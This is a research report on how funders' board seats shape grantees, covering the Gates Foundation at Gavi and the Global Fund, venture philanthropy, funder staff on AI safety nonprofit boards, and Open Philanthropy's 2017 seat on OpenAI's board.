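Even a clear result wouldn't show whether the employee had made a good argument or the chief executive had feared losing the next grant. Board minutes and confidential interviews with former chief executives could help distinguish the two. Researchers would also have to use a single list of the funder's preferred topics from before the employee joined the board. If they updated the list every year, a grantee that had persuaded the funder to adopt its agenda would look like one that had given in to the funder.

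## Case studies from global health and venture philanthropy

Case studies can sometimes show who argued for what at a board meeting and what the organization did afterwards, which statistics on grants can't. They are easiest where funders sit on boards openly, as the Gates Foundation does in global health. Venture philanthropy borrows its methods from investors in young companies, and some of its funders also take board seats routinely.

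### The Gates Foundation's seat at Gavi

Gavi pays for vaccines in poor countries. It started in 2000 with a $750 million commitment from the Gates Foundation. The foundation's influence began before Gavi had a board. According to *Emergence of multilateral proto-institutions in global health and new approaches to governance*, Bill Gates held a dinner shortly after a 1998 summit on falling vaccination rates. The guests included possible funders, activists and a working group set up by the World Bank's president, and they discussed new ways to pay for children's vaccines.

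Gavi's board has 27 voting members under its statutes as amended in June 2018 (Gavi, 2018).

| Who holds the seats | Votes |
|---|---|
| Independent members | 9 |
| Governments of developing countries | 5 |
| Donor governments | 5 |
| World Health Organization, UNICEF and World Bank | 3 |
| Vaccine manufacturers | 2 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| Civil society | 1 |
| Research and technical health institutes | 1 |

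The foundation therefore has just under 4 percent of the votes but has pledged about 16 percent of the money. It pledged $1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030, and Gavi's *Resource Mobilisation Update* (2026) puts total pledges for the period at $10 billion. The foundation's share of new money may be higher, because several governments included earlier commitments in their pledges (Donor Tracker, 2026).

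The board tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 27 vote, ten opponents can block a proposal, so the foundation would need nine allies to block one.

The Gates Foundation's seat on Gavi's board is secure. Under Gavi's *By-Laws of October 29, 2008* (2020), the foundation chooses its own board member, can replace that person at any time, and keeps the seat until it gives notice or leaves the seat empty for more than a year. The by-laws don't make the seat depend on further donations. Donor governments have no such guarantee, because they share out their five seats according to what each has promised to give. The Biden administration had pledged about $1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 (KFF, *The U.S. Government and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*), as much as the Gates Foundation. The Trump administration made no pledge, and Ravelo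 reported in *Scoop* (January 2026) that the United States was no longer on the board.

Most directors of Gavi, a Swiss foundation, openly serve as representatives. Under its statutes, board members don't have to take decisions that conflict with the rules and policies of the organizations they represent. The American duty of loyalty has no such exception. Gavi also publishes its board members' affiliations. Its *Declarations of Interest* (2026) lists one director, Greg Widmyer, as a senior adviser at the Gates Foundation.

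### A vote the foundation lost

In the mid-2000s Gavi's board disagreed about whether to pay only for vaccines or also for health system strengthening, meaning the staff, transport and clinics that deliver vaccines. Julian Lob-Levyt, Gavi's chief executive from 2004 to 2010, wanted Gavi to fund it. Evaluations commissioned by Gavi supported the idea, as did the British and Norwegian governments, both major donors. The Gates Foundation, the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) and senior vaccine experts opposed it.

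Storeng (2014), in *The GAVI Alliance and the ‘Gates approach’ to health system strengthening*, reconstructed the dispute from documents, meetings she attended, and interviews with 22 senior people at Gavi, UN agencies, donors and universities. One supporter of the new spending told her that Bill Gates had often privately called it "a complete waste of money" and said none of his money would go to it.

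The opponents thought that "health systems" was too vague a goal to measure and that pursuing it could change Gavi's basic mission. Most of the vaccine experts Storeng interviewed shared those doubts, and may well have formed them independently of the foundation.

The board narrowly approved the new spending in 2005, and Gavi committed $568 million to it in 53 countries between 2007 and 2010. The foundation lost on a major question of strategy even though it had supplied Gavi's first money, had a seat on the board and opposed the plan loudly. Gavi later merged that board into the present one, so today's voting rules don't explain the result. The more likely explanation is that the other side also included large donors.

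### What happened after the vote

Lob-Levyt's team had wanted to give countries flexible money with few conditions, but the resulting program was much closer to what the opponents could accept. A former board member told Storeng that he had asked Gavi to judge the spending by figures countries already collected. USAID and the Gates Foundation insisted on measures tied to vaccination coverage, and his request failed. Gavi came to judge the program by vaccination coverage and later made part of the money depend on meeting vaccination targets.

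This is closest to shaping the agenda, among the channels of influence described earlier. A funder that loses the vote on whether to start a program can still help decide what counts as success, and the staff will then design the program to meet that measure.

The Gates Foundation's influence at Gavi also came partly from deference. A former employee recalled that he and his colleagues used to "roll down" their posters about health systems when Bill Gates visited Gavi's headquarters, because they knew Gates disliked that work. The story doesn't involve a vote or even a request, so the deference probably had more to do with the foundation's money and its founder's reputation than with its board seat.

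By December 2012 most of the original supporters had left Gavi. One official could think of only two people on a staff of about 120 who would call health systems their specialty. Storeng also reports, only as a rumor, that Gavi pushed Lob-Levyt out because of his views.

The interviews have obvious weaknesses as evidence. Storeng is critical of the foundation's approach to health. Her sources are anonymous, and several had been on the side that later lost ground, so they had a motive to blame a powerful opponent. USAID also wanted the same measures as the foundation, and the financial crisis gave every donor a reason to prefer results it could count. The foundation may have been decisive, or its side might have prevailed without it.

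Gavi (2011) described the policy more favorably, saying that the money helped countries deal with weaknesses they had identified themselves. In its 2010 policy on board service, the foundation said it held seats at Gavi and the Global Fund to oversee its own money and the projects it paid for, a narrower role than the one Storeng's sources describe.

The program's supporters kept its budget, but for a purpose that opponents had largely determined. Gavi's board approved $1.3 billion for the program for 2016 to 2020, according to the Center for Global Development. By 2018, Gavi's statutes listed strengthening health systems among its purposes, but only as a means of getting vaccines to people.

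### A joint fund that shrank

A second dispute began in March 2009, when Lob-Levyt and the head of the Global Fund offered to work with other donors on health systems as a whole. Within days, an international task force recommended a joint "platform" through which Gavi, the Global Fund, the World Bank and others would fund national health plans.

*The Health Systems Funding Platform* (Hill, Vermeiren and colleagues, 2011) draws on 24 interviews conducted while the organizations were still negotiating the plan. Gavi's staff firmly supported it. Interviewees said that Bill Gates explicitly opposed the proposal put to Gavi's board. He also began to attend more board meetings in person, which people took as a sign of how strongly he felt.

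The platform went ahead in a much smaller form. Gavi and the Global Fund planned to use a common application form, but each organization kept control of its own money and the World Bank kept its own procedures.

Any of several other factors could have shrunk the platform without Gates. In early 2009 its designers had expected new financing methods to raise an extra $10 billion a year for health, but much less was available after the financial crisis. The World Bank couldn't easily change its rules for one program. Some members of the Global Fund's board objected to the plan because they feared losing their focus on three diseases. Lob-Levyt resigned in October 2010, and Gavi's incoming chair, Dagfinn Høybråten, attributed the renewed emphasis on vaccines to the tight economic climate.

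Hill and colleagues acknowledge that, as outsiders, they had limited access to confidential information. They found that some donor governments took one position on Gavi's board and a different one on the Global Fund's, so you can't always tell how a director will vote from who employs her.

Case studies like these can show how influence can work and in what order things happened, but not how often it works that way. Both studies cover the same dispute, on a subject that a senior Gavi official told Storeng was probably the most contentious the board had ever faced. A study of a dozen routine decisions might have found that the foundation agreed with everyone else, or that before the board met, the staff had dropped anything the foundation disliked.

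McNeill and Sandberg (2014) examined why the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank cooperated as well as they did in Gavi. They concluded, partly from interviews, that the Gates Foundation's money was crucial, but that the organizations also had to trust one another.

### A shared seat at the Global Fund

The Global Fund pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Its *Board Decisions* records the change that gave the board 20 voting members, each with one vote. Seven represent developing countries, eight represent donors, and the other five represent nonprofits, affected communities, business and private foundations.

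Private foundations share one seat on the Global Fund's board, with 5 percent of the votes. The bylaws don't reserve the seat for the Gates Foundation, but an undated list on the wiki SourceWatch shows it held by Kieran Daly, a deputy director at Gates, with an alternate from the Kaiser Family Foundation, which studies health policy. Whoever holds the seat is supposed to speak for other foundations as well as their own.

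The Global Fund is careful about giving votes to new donors. Aidspan, which reports on the organization, describes the board as delicately balanced between donors and the countries and groups that carry out the work. When more governments began to give, the board created one non-voting seat for those that had pledged at least $10 million but had no voting representative, so that they could join discussions without changing the balance of votes.

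We know much less about what the foundation has done with this seat. Hill and colleagues describe resistance on the Global Fund's board to the joint platform, but they link Gates's opposition only to Gavi.

### Board seats in venture philanthropy

Funders on the boards of Gavi and the Global Fund share decisions with many other members, whereas a board seat in venture philanthropy is supposed to help the funder build the organization.

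The idea became popular after Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman published *Virtuous Capital* in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1997. They argued that foundations typically paid for programs for a short time and neglected the organizations that ran them. They thought foundations could learn from venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, stay involved for years, pay for growth, and often join the board, where they help with strategy and hiring.

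But a board seat serves a different purpose in a company. A venture capitalist owns part of the company and makes money if it grows, so their interests often align. The investor can also leave by selling its shares, which takes no money out of the company. A foundation owns no part of the nonprofit, which loses some of its income when the foundation leaves. Bruce Sievers, who ran a foundation in San Francisco, objected in *If Pigs Had Wings* (1997) that nonprofits also have no equivalent of profit to show whether they are succeeding. A funder and a chief executive who disagree about strategy may therefore never find out who was right.

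New Profit, which Vanessa Kirsch founded in Boston in 1998, put the proposal into practice. It gives a small number of growing nonprofits several years of funding and assigns each a member of its own staff, who typically joins the nonprofit's board. Its early grantees included Citizen Schools, which runs after-school programs, and Jumpstart, which works with preschool children. New Profit also encouraged grantees to use a "balanced scorecard," a management tool for setting targets for an organization's finances, operations and results.

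The same person may therefore propose a strategy, approve it, and then tell the funder whether the nonprofit has met its targets. Fama and Jensen wanted to separate the first two roles. The chief executive gets an adviser who knows the organization well, but anyone at the funder who could hear a complaint about the adviser will already have heard the adviser's side.

Letts and Ryan later interviewed nonprofit leaders about funders closely involved in their work (*Filling the Performance Gap*, 2003). The leaders were broadly positive, especially about help with strategy, though they were well aware of the funder's power. This is encouraging, but Letts and Ryan had helped to propose the approach, and people who still hope for grants have a reason to speak well of their funders.

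The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed grantees of many foundations for *More than Money* (2008) and found that help beyond the grant made a clear difference only when it was intensive, while a few hours of occasional advice did little. This supports New Profit's decision to concentrate on a few organizations, but it doesn't show that the helper needs a vote on the board. An adviser who spent as much time with the chief executive might do as much good as a board member.

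### How AI safety differs

The foundation could lose the vote at Gavi because Britain and Norway had money of their own. Even the United States, the third-largest donor in recent years, has provided only 13 percent of Gavi's funding since 2000, according to KFF. Gavi staff who annoyed one donor could turn to others. An AI safety nonprofit that gets 70 percent of its budget from one funder lacks that protection, and its board is unlikely to include governments that could oppose the funder without worrying about next year's grant.

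A single vote also counts for more on a board of five than on Gavi's board of 27, so both the seat and the funder's money would probably matter more at a small AI safety nonprofit. Close advisers like those New Profit provides are a better comparison, but there is much less evidence on how funders use their votes in such arrangements.

A small nonprofit could still copy Gavi's practice of writing down who may appoint a director and publishing whom each director represents. But it should be more careful than Gavi about when a funder's right to appoint a director ends, for example by having it lapse with the grant. Gavi's by-laws would let the Gates Foundation keep its seat even if it stopped giving.

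## Which AI safety nonprofits have had funder staff on their boards

Gavi publishes whom each of its directors represents, but AI safety nonprofits often publish only names. Finding funder staff on their boards therefore means comparing team pages, tax returns and biographies. Such records exist for seven prominent organizations: Redwood Research, Epoch AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. GovAI researches AI policy, and ARC studies how to keep future AI systems in line with human interests. METR tests advanced AI agents to learn whether developers might lose control of them. FAR.AI works on AI security, and Apollo Research looks for AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

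Of the seven nonprofits, only Redwood definitely had employees of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as voting board members. Epoch may have had one. GovAI and METR had Open Philanthropy staff as advisers. The records don't show a current Coefficient employee on any of the seven boards in late 2026, but several of the lists are incomplete or out of date. Including OpenAI, where Karnofsky took a board seat in 2017, would add an eighth organization and a second definite case.

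| Organization | Person and tie to the funder | Role at the organization | Dates | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Holden Karnofsky, senior leader at Open Philanthropy | Director, with a vote | 2021 to November 2023 | Has left both |
| Redwood Research | Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy grantmaker | Director, with a vote | 2023 to August 2024 | Has left both; works at METR |
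| Redwood Research | Paul Christiano, technical adviser to Open Philanthropy but not staff | Director, with a vote | 2021 to June 2023 | Has left the board; runs ARC |
| Epoch AI | Ajeya Cotra, at Coefficient until at least 2025 | Apparently a director | On the team page in April 2026 | Works at METR |
| Epoch AI | Tom Davidson, at Open Philanthropy in 2022 | Adviser, later apparently a director | Adviser in 2022; on the team page in April 2026 | Employer unconfirmed |
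| GovAI | Ajeya Cotra, senior program officer at Open Philanthropy | Advisory board member | May 2024 | Not on the board |
| METR | Holden Karnofsky, director of AI strategy at Open Philanthropy | Unpaid adviser | November 2024 | No longer affiliated |
| METR | Paul Christiano, technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | Director and technical adviser | Unpublished | No longer affiliated |
| ARC | Paul Christiano, technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | Founder and director | Since 2021 | Still executive director and a director |

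The dates for Redwood come from its Form 990 returns, which ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* reproduces for 2021 to 2024. Karnofsky, Cotra and Christiano all served there without pay. Most of the other dates come from copies of web pages, which show that someone had a role at a given time but not when they started.

A second table gives the most recent directors whom each organization has named, including those with no known tie to a funder.

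| Organization | Directors | Date | Current funder employee among them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Nate Thomas, Buck Shlegeris, Ammon Bartram | End of 2024 | None identified |
| Epoch AI | Apparently Jaime Sevilla, María de la Lama, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson | April 2026 | Unclear |
| GovAI | Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Helen Toner | November 2026 | None identified |
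| METR | Adam Gleave, Emma Abele, possibly others | 2026 | None identified |
| ARC | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Ben Hoskin | September 2026 | None identified |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave, Lawrence Chan, Sawyer Bernath; Bri Treece by November | July and November 2026 | None identified |
| Apollo Research | Daniel Kokotajlo and two others | January 2026 | Kokotajlo is independent of its funders; others unclear |

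Neither table covers the Center for AI Safety, the research training program MATS, the research center Constellation, or the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology experts in government. Funders may have had seats at any of them. We also can't infer how common such seats are across the field from seven organizations chosen for their prominence.

### The same few people

Almost all the ties in the first table involve Karnofsky, Cotra or Christiano. According to *Paul Christiano*, an undated EA Forum profile, Christiano was also on the board of Ought, another AI research nonprofit, while he was running ARC and advising Open Philanthropy.

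Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have placed staff on AI safety boards as systematically as New Profit places staff on its grantees' boards. The pattern looks more like organizations in a small field repeatedly turning to the same experts. A chance baseline like Zajac's is meant to detect this kind of coincidence.

Even so, holding several roles can give one person a good deal of influence. Ajeya Cotra led Coefficient's technical AI safety program in 2024, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. That May, she was also on Redwood's board and GovAI's advisory board. Someone in that position hears about plans and problems at several organizations, and what she learns at one may affect her advice to another even if she keeps it confidential.

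Cotra left Redwood's board in August 2024, at least a year before Coefficient publicly discouraged board service. The public rule therefore couldn't have prompted her departure, though an internal one could have.

### Epoch AI's board and budget

When Epoch launched in 2022, it named Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy as an adviser and said it was collaborating closely with the funder. By April 2026, Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* grouped Davidson and Cotra with Epoch's executive director and its head of operations. This group is separate from the staff and the advisers, so it is probably the board.

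Epoch does not list an employer for Davidson or Cotra there. Cotra contributed to Coefficient's strategy for AI giving in 2025 and had joined METR's staff by November 2026. If she joined Epoch's board before leaving Coefficient, an employee of Epoch's main funder had a vote on the board. Otherwise, she was already a former employee when she joined.

If the group is the full board, at least two of its four members have worked for the same funder, and two votes can block a proposal under ordinary majority rules. No public evidence shows that Davidson and Cotra vote together, and if they did, shared views could explain it.

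Epoch depends on Coefficient far more than its board's makeup suggests. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient totaling about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026. The other donations with published amounts total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied roughly 96 percent of the combined amount. This figure excludes donations under $70,000, a Schmidt Sciences donation of undisclosed size, and Epoch's contracts with companies and governments.

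### Advice that GovAI promised to follow

In its annual report for 2023, GovAI named five advisory board members as of May 2024. Cotra was the only one who worked for a funder. The others worked at Google DeepMind, research institutes and a technology company.

In an undated account of its governance, GovAI said it was committed to following the advisory board's recommendations, although they weren't yet binding. It also said most of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy. An adviser in that position could have nearly as much influence as a director, without a director's legal duties.

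Until GovAI became independent, legal authority over it belonged to the trustees of Effective Ventures, the charity that sponsored it. Those trustees included funder staff. Anyone who checked only GovAI's advisory board would have missed the people who could overrule it. The same problem arises with other young nonprofits that have a sponsor, as Apollo did until 2026.

GovAI said it would ask team members and affiliates with moderate or strong conflicts of interest to stay out of the affected decision, and those with strong conflicts not to offer opinions either. If this rule covered advisory board members, Cotra should not have offered opinions when the board discussed GovAI's next request to Open Philanthropy. GovAI could also apply the rule to a disagreement over strategy, for example, if someone there judged the conflict serious enough. None of the eight funders whose policies are described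 above has a published rule that covers so many of a grantee's decisions.

GovAI expected to revise the advisory board in 2024 and then make it the official board. By November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed four directors, only two of whom, McCauley and Toner, had been on the advisory board. None of the four worked for a funder.

### When an adviser's employer isn't a funder

It isn't clear whether METR is a Coefficient grantee. In November 2026, METR named more than a dozen funding sources on its website and said there were many others, but it didn't mention Coefficient. METR began as a project of ARC, which had received over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*.

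METR's *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a former unpaid adviser who is no longer affiliated with the organization. If Open Philanthropy wasn't funding METR, his advice couldn't have implied anything about METR's next grant. But METR might still have hoped for money later, and organizations that want a funder's support can be just as attentive to its advice as those that already have it.

### Founders and other funders

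A founder who sits on a nonprofit's board is a different case from an employee whom a funder places there. Christiano was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, but his seat on ARC's board follows naturally from his having founded ARC.

Jaan Tallinn is a donor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. A donor who helps found an organization may have shaped its purpose before anyone asked for a grant, and the other directors may defer to him both as a founder and as a source of money. Tallinn is also giving his own money, like the substantial donors in Fama and Jensen's theory, and has no employer whose priorities could conflict with the nonprofit's.

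But donors don't always have a role at the nonprofits they fund. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he helps finance, gave another $646,000 in 2026. He doesn't appear among Epoch's apparent directors or advisers.

Michael Aird is the AI program director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and runs pooled funds. He is also a GovAI affiliate, part of a group made up mostly of outside researchers. GovAI's team page doesn't mention affiliates having any authority over the organization, so this tie ranks near the bottom in influence.

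Foundations outside the AI safety movement also have staff on the boards of AI nonprofits. Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists Lori McGlinchey of the Ford Foundation as a director, alongside people from Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and other companies. Partnership on AI gives employers for most of its directors, which makes such ties much easier to find. But the list doesn't show whether Ford funds the organization, or whether McGlinchey represents Ford or serves in a personal capacity.

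When Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in January 2026, it reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent of both the company and its funders (Apollo Research, 2026). The first was Daniel Kokotajlo, who also advises Epoch. Funders or investors could still hold the other two seats, a majority. If the board grows to six members, a second seat will be reserved under the same rule.

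### Directors from other grantees

A board without any funder employees may still have many members who depend on the funder. Shlegeris runs Redwood and sits on ARC's board. Adam Gleave, a METR director, is chief executive of FAR.AI (METR, *Adam Gleave*). Nate Thomas, who chairs Redwood's board, is chief executive of Constellation (Redwood Research, *Nate Thomas*).

Shlegeris owes ARC a duty of loyalty and doesn't work for Coefficient. But Coefficient is a major funder of Redwood, so he has a strong interest in staying on good terms with it. If ARC's board voted on whether to criticize Coefficient publicly, he might be no freer to vote yes than a Coefficient employee would be.

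These directors also bring expertise, and a small field has few candidates. Two organizations competing for the same funder's money may not want that funder to control either of them. Still, a nonprofit that wants independence from its main funder should ask prospective directors where they work and who funds their employers.

### Ties from grantees to funders

Open Philanthropy's technical advisers could affect grants without appearing on its organization chart. When an adviser also runs a nonprofit that the funder supports, as Christiano did, the grantee may have more influence over the funder than the funder has over the grantee. A full account of such ties would also cover the former Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which advised Open Philanthropy on grants within that movement.

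Christiano now has a more formal role at another funder. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported in September 2026 that he was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. If ARC asked the foundation for money, he would be running the applicant while helping to govern the donor, which would be a more serious grantmaking conflict than any a technical adviser faces.

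People also move from grantees to funders. Ryan Fugate ran operations at GovAI before he joined Open Philanthropy in June 2025. He became chief of staff of its AI governance and policy team, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate*. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Coefficient had hired Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient had supported from early on. Watney now oversees Coefficient's work on American AI policy.

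A funder employee who used to work for a grantee knows which projects worked and which claims in an application to doubt. He may also overrate his old colleagues, which could make the funder's grants less fair. Hiring from grantees doesn't give a funder more say over them, but it helps explain why they so often agree with the funder, since some of the funder's views may have come from people it once funded.

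### What the public record misses

Nonprofits' websites can make ties to funders appear to last longer than they did. In September 2025, Redwood Research's page *Ajeya Cotra* still listed her as a board member, 13 months after the end date in its tax return. In November 2024, METR still described Karnofsky as Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, although he had announced his departure that year in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. GovAI's general "About" page describes its board as including people from philanthropy, which doesn't match its current list of directors.

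Tax returns are more reliable about dates but slow to appear. The latest for Redwood covers 2024, so someone could have joined its board in early 2025 without appearing in a public return yet. Redwood's returns for 2021 and 2022 list Karnofsky as treasurer and Christiano as secretary, so a search for the word "director" would miss both. You need Redwood's early description of its three-person board to confirm that they were on it. The returns also list Redwood's current chief executive as Michael Shlegeris, while ARC calls him Buck, so an automated comparison of the two boards could easily fail to match the names.

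Informal contact is even harder to trace, because it doesn't appear on team pages. Redwood used to run Constellation as a shared office, and said that people from Open Philanthropy and several AI safety nonprofits often worked there. A grantmaker who has lunch with a grantee's researchers every week may learn more about their plans, and influence them more, than a listed adviser who talks to the chief executive twice a year.

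Board observers are probably the most important gap in the public record. Nonprofits don't have to name them on Form 990, and none of the seven organizations lists any on its team page. If Coefficient's employees take its suggestion to observe board meetings instead of joining boards, fewer of them will appear in public lists of directors, but just as many or more could attend board meetings.

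## The OpenAI grant of 2017 that came with a board seat

Funders rarely explain in public why they want a seat on a grantee's board. Open Philanthropy did so when it announced its grant to OpenAI in March 2017, and also published the questions it would later ask to judge the arrangement. OpenAI has since become one of the world's leading AI companies, and a lawsuit has revealed much about its early board. We therefore know much more about this seat than about any other in AI safety, although we know very little about what Holden Karnofsky achieved with it.

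### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal that combined $10 million a year in unrestricted funding for three years with a board seat for Karnofsky. He and one other director, whom Open Philanthropy (2017) didn't name, would together oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Good Ventures gave the same reason on its website. Open Philanthropy argued that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, a laboratory building the technology would matter far more than a group that only studied the risks. Such laboratories would also affect whether researchers saw safety as a respectable career.

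Most leading AI laboratories belonged to large companies, where a philanthropist's money made little difference. OpenAI was doing similar work as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy "jumped at the opportunity," Karnofsky told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2018).

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. He expected to argue for three things:

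- research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, as long as there was promising work to do
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future
- high-quality basic research

Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups focused on AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

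This was closer to what New Profit's staff do for their grantees than to what an ordinary director does. He could have made the weekly visits and argued for all three things without a board seat, but the seat gave him a vote and probably made it harder for OpenAI's leaders to stop inviting him.

Open Philanthropy also expected to understand AI research better, get to know top researchers and be in a stronger position to promote its ideas in the field. It could have gained these benefits even if Karnofsky had not influenced OpenAI at all.

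When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasized distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy worried that this might be dangerous, for example if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, though it expected some in the future.

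### The personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, the two OpenAI researchers who advised it on technical questions, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties created a grantmaking conflict. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were the two organizations that best fit its plan. It relied largely on its technical advisers for that judgment, and at least two of them worked at OpenAI. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organizations. But it didn't say whether the advisers from OpenAI had given an opinion on their own employer, so readers couldn't tell how much of the case for the grant came from people who worked there.

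Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that he and Cari Tuna approved Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy didn't say who would decide whether to renew OpenAI's grant. If Karnofsky took part, he would be judging whether his own work as a director had been worth $30 million. The Gates Foundation's rules would have barred him from giving final approval.

Karnofsky also had a conflict of interest in governing OpenAI, because his partner, Daniela Amodei, worked there while he was on the board. This gave him a personal interest in decisions about pay and management, separate from the funder's interest. Even if we knew how he had voted on such decisions, it would be hard to say which interest had influenced him.

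Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing these ties. A few months later it stopped disclosing such relationships by default, and it might not have published them then.

### Karnofsky's years on the board

Loeber used tax returns and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* to work out who was on the board and when. At the end of 2017 the six directors were Karnofsky, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer. After Musk left in February 2018, the board may briefly have had only four members, Karnofsky and three of OpenAI's co-founders. It had eight by the end of 2019, which reduced the weight of Karnofsky's vote.

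| Event | Date | Was an Open Philanthropy employee on the board? |
|---|---|---|
| Musk seeks more control of OpenAI | Fall 2017 | Yes, Karnofsky |
| Musk leaves the board | February 2018 | Yes, Karnofsky |
| OpenAI announces a for-profit arm | March 2019 | Yes, Karnofsky |
| The grant's three years end | About March 2020 | Yes, Karnofsky |
| Researchers who left to found Anthropic try to get Altman removed | By 2021 | Probably, Karnofsky |
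| Helen Toner joins the board | September 2021 | Unclear, since Karnofsky left that fall |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | No |
| The board removes Altman, who returns within days | November 2023 | No |

Creating the for-profit arm was probably the most important change at OpenAI in these years. It let OpenAI raise money from investors while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. OpenAI listed Karnofsky as a director when it announced the change, but neither he nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly how he voted or what he argued for.

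The change also weakened Open Philanthropy's financial influence. Later in 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than 30 times Open Philanthropy's entire grant. OpenAI's leaders may still have respected Karnofsky's judgment, but they had little reason to worry about losing $10 million a year. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect a funder's seat to matter less under these conditions.

The board was apparently also asked to replace Altman. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times article about the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. According to three people familiar with the matter, the group's leader and others went to the board to try to push Altman out, and left when they failed. The newspaper dated the departures to 2021. Karnofsky was a director until that fall, so he was probably on the board at the time.

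Anthropic's founders included Dario and Daniela Amodei, so Karnofsky would have had a strong reason to stay out of the decision. No public account describes what he did or whether the board held a vote. But Altman kept his job while an Open Philanthropy employee was on the board, and he briefly lost it two years after the last such employee had left.

### Karnofsky's departure and Toner's arrival

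Karnofsky resigned in the fall of 2021. According to Loeber, he cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI didn't announce his departure at the time, and his name disappeared from its website between October and November. The stated conflict came from his marriage, not his job at Open Philanthropy, so an Open Philanthropy employee without that tie could presumably have stayed on the board.

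OpenAI announced on September 8, 2021, that Helen Toner was joining its board. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. OpenAI (2021) said she had previously advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy while at Open Philanthropy, but didn't describe her as a funder's representative or as Karnofsky's replacement. Altman and Brockman both welcomed her expertise. Open Philanthropy had also funded CSET's launch, so Toner was a former employee of the funder who now worked for one of its grantees.

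Loeber thinks Karnofsky passed his seat on to Toner, because both had worked at Open Philanthropy and because he believed the seat was permanent. The timing fits, since OpenAI added Toner's name to its website at about the time it removed Karnofsky's. But a reader commenting on Loeber's article said the agreement for an Open Philanthropy seat had lasted only three years. If so, Karnofsky could have nominated Toner, but he couldn't have forced the other directors to accept her, and she couldn't have chosen her own successor. Neither Loeber nor the reader cited the agreement.

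In 2018 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy and that he was just filling it for the time being. In January 2023 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the grant had given Open Philanthropy a seat "for a few years." These statements could both be true if Open Philanthropy had a right to the seat until 2020 and the other directors then let Karnofsky stay for another year and a half. He would then have changed from the funder's representative to an ordinary director who worked for the funder, and outsiders wouldn't have noticed any difference.

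We know that Karnofsky left the board and that Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined at about the same time. It is speculation that he chose her or that Open Philanthropy had a right to fill the seat. He may well have recommended her, since boards often ask departing directors for names. A recommendation would have given him some lasting influence over who governed OpenAI, but it wouldn't have made Toner answerable to Open Philanthropy.

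Paul Christiano, a former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and became a nonvoting observer on the company's board, though Axios reported that he was joining both boards. The foundation emphasized his government work and alignment research, and didn't present the seat as a funder's.

### The removal of Sam Altman

Three directors left in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. On November 17, four of them removed Altman as chief executive: Toner, Sutskever, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora.

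If the board needed a majority of all six members, the decision required four votes, so each of the four could have prevented it. If the three departed directors had still been on the board, it would have required five. Loeber thinks the removal would have been less likely if even one of them had stayed or had a suitable replacement.

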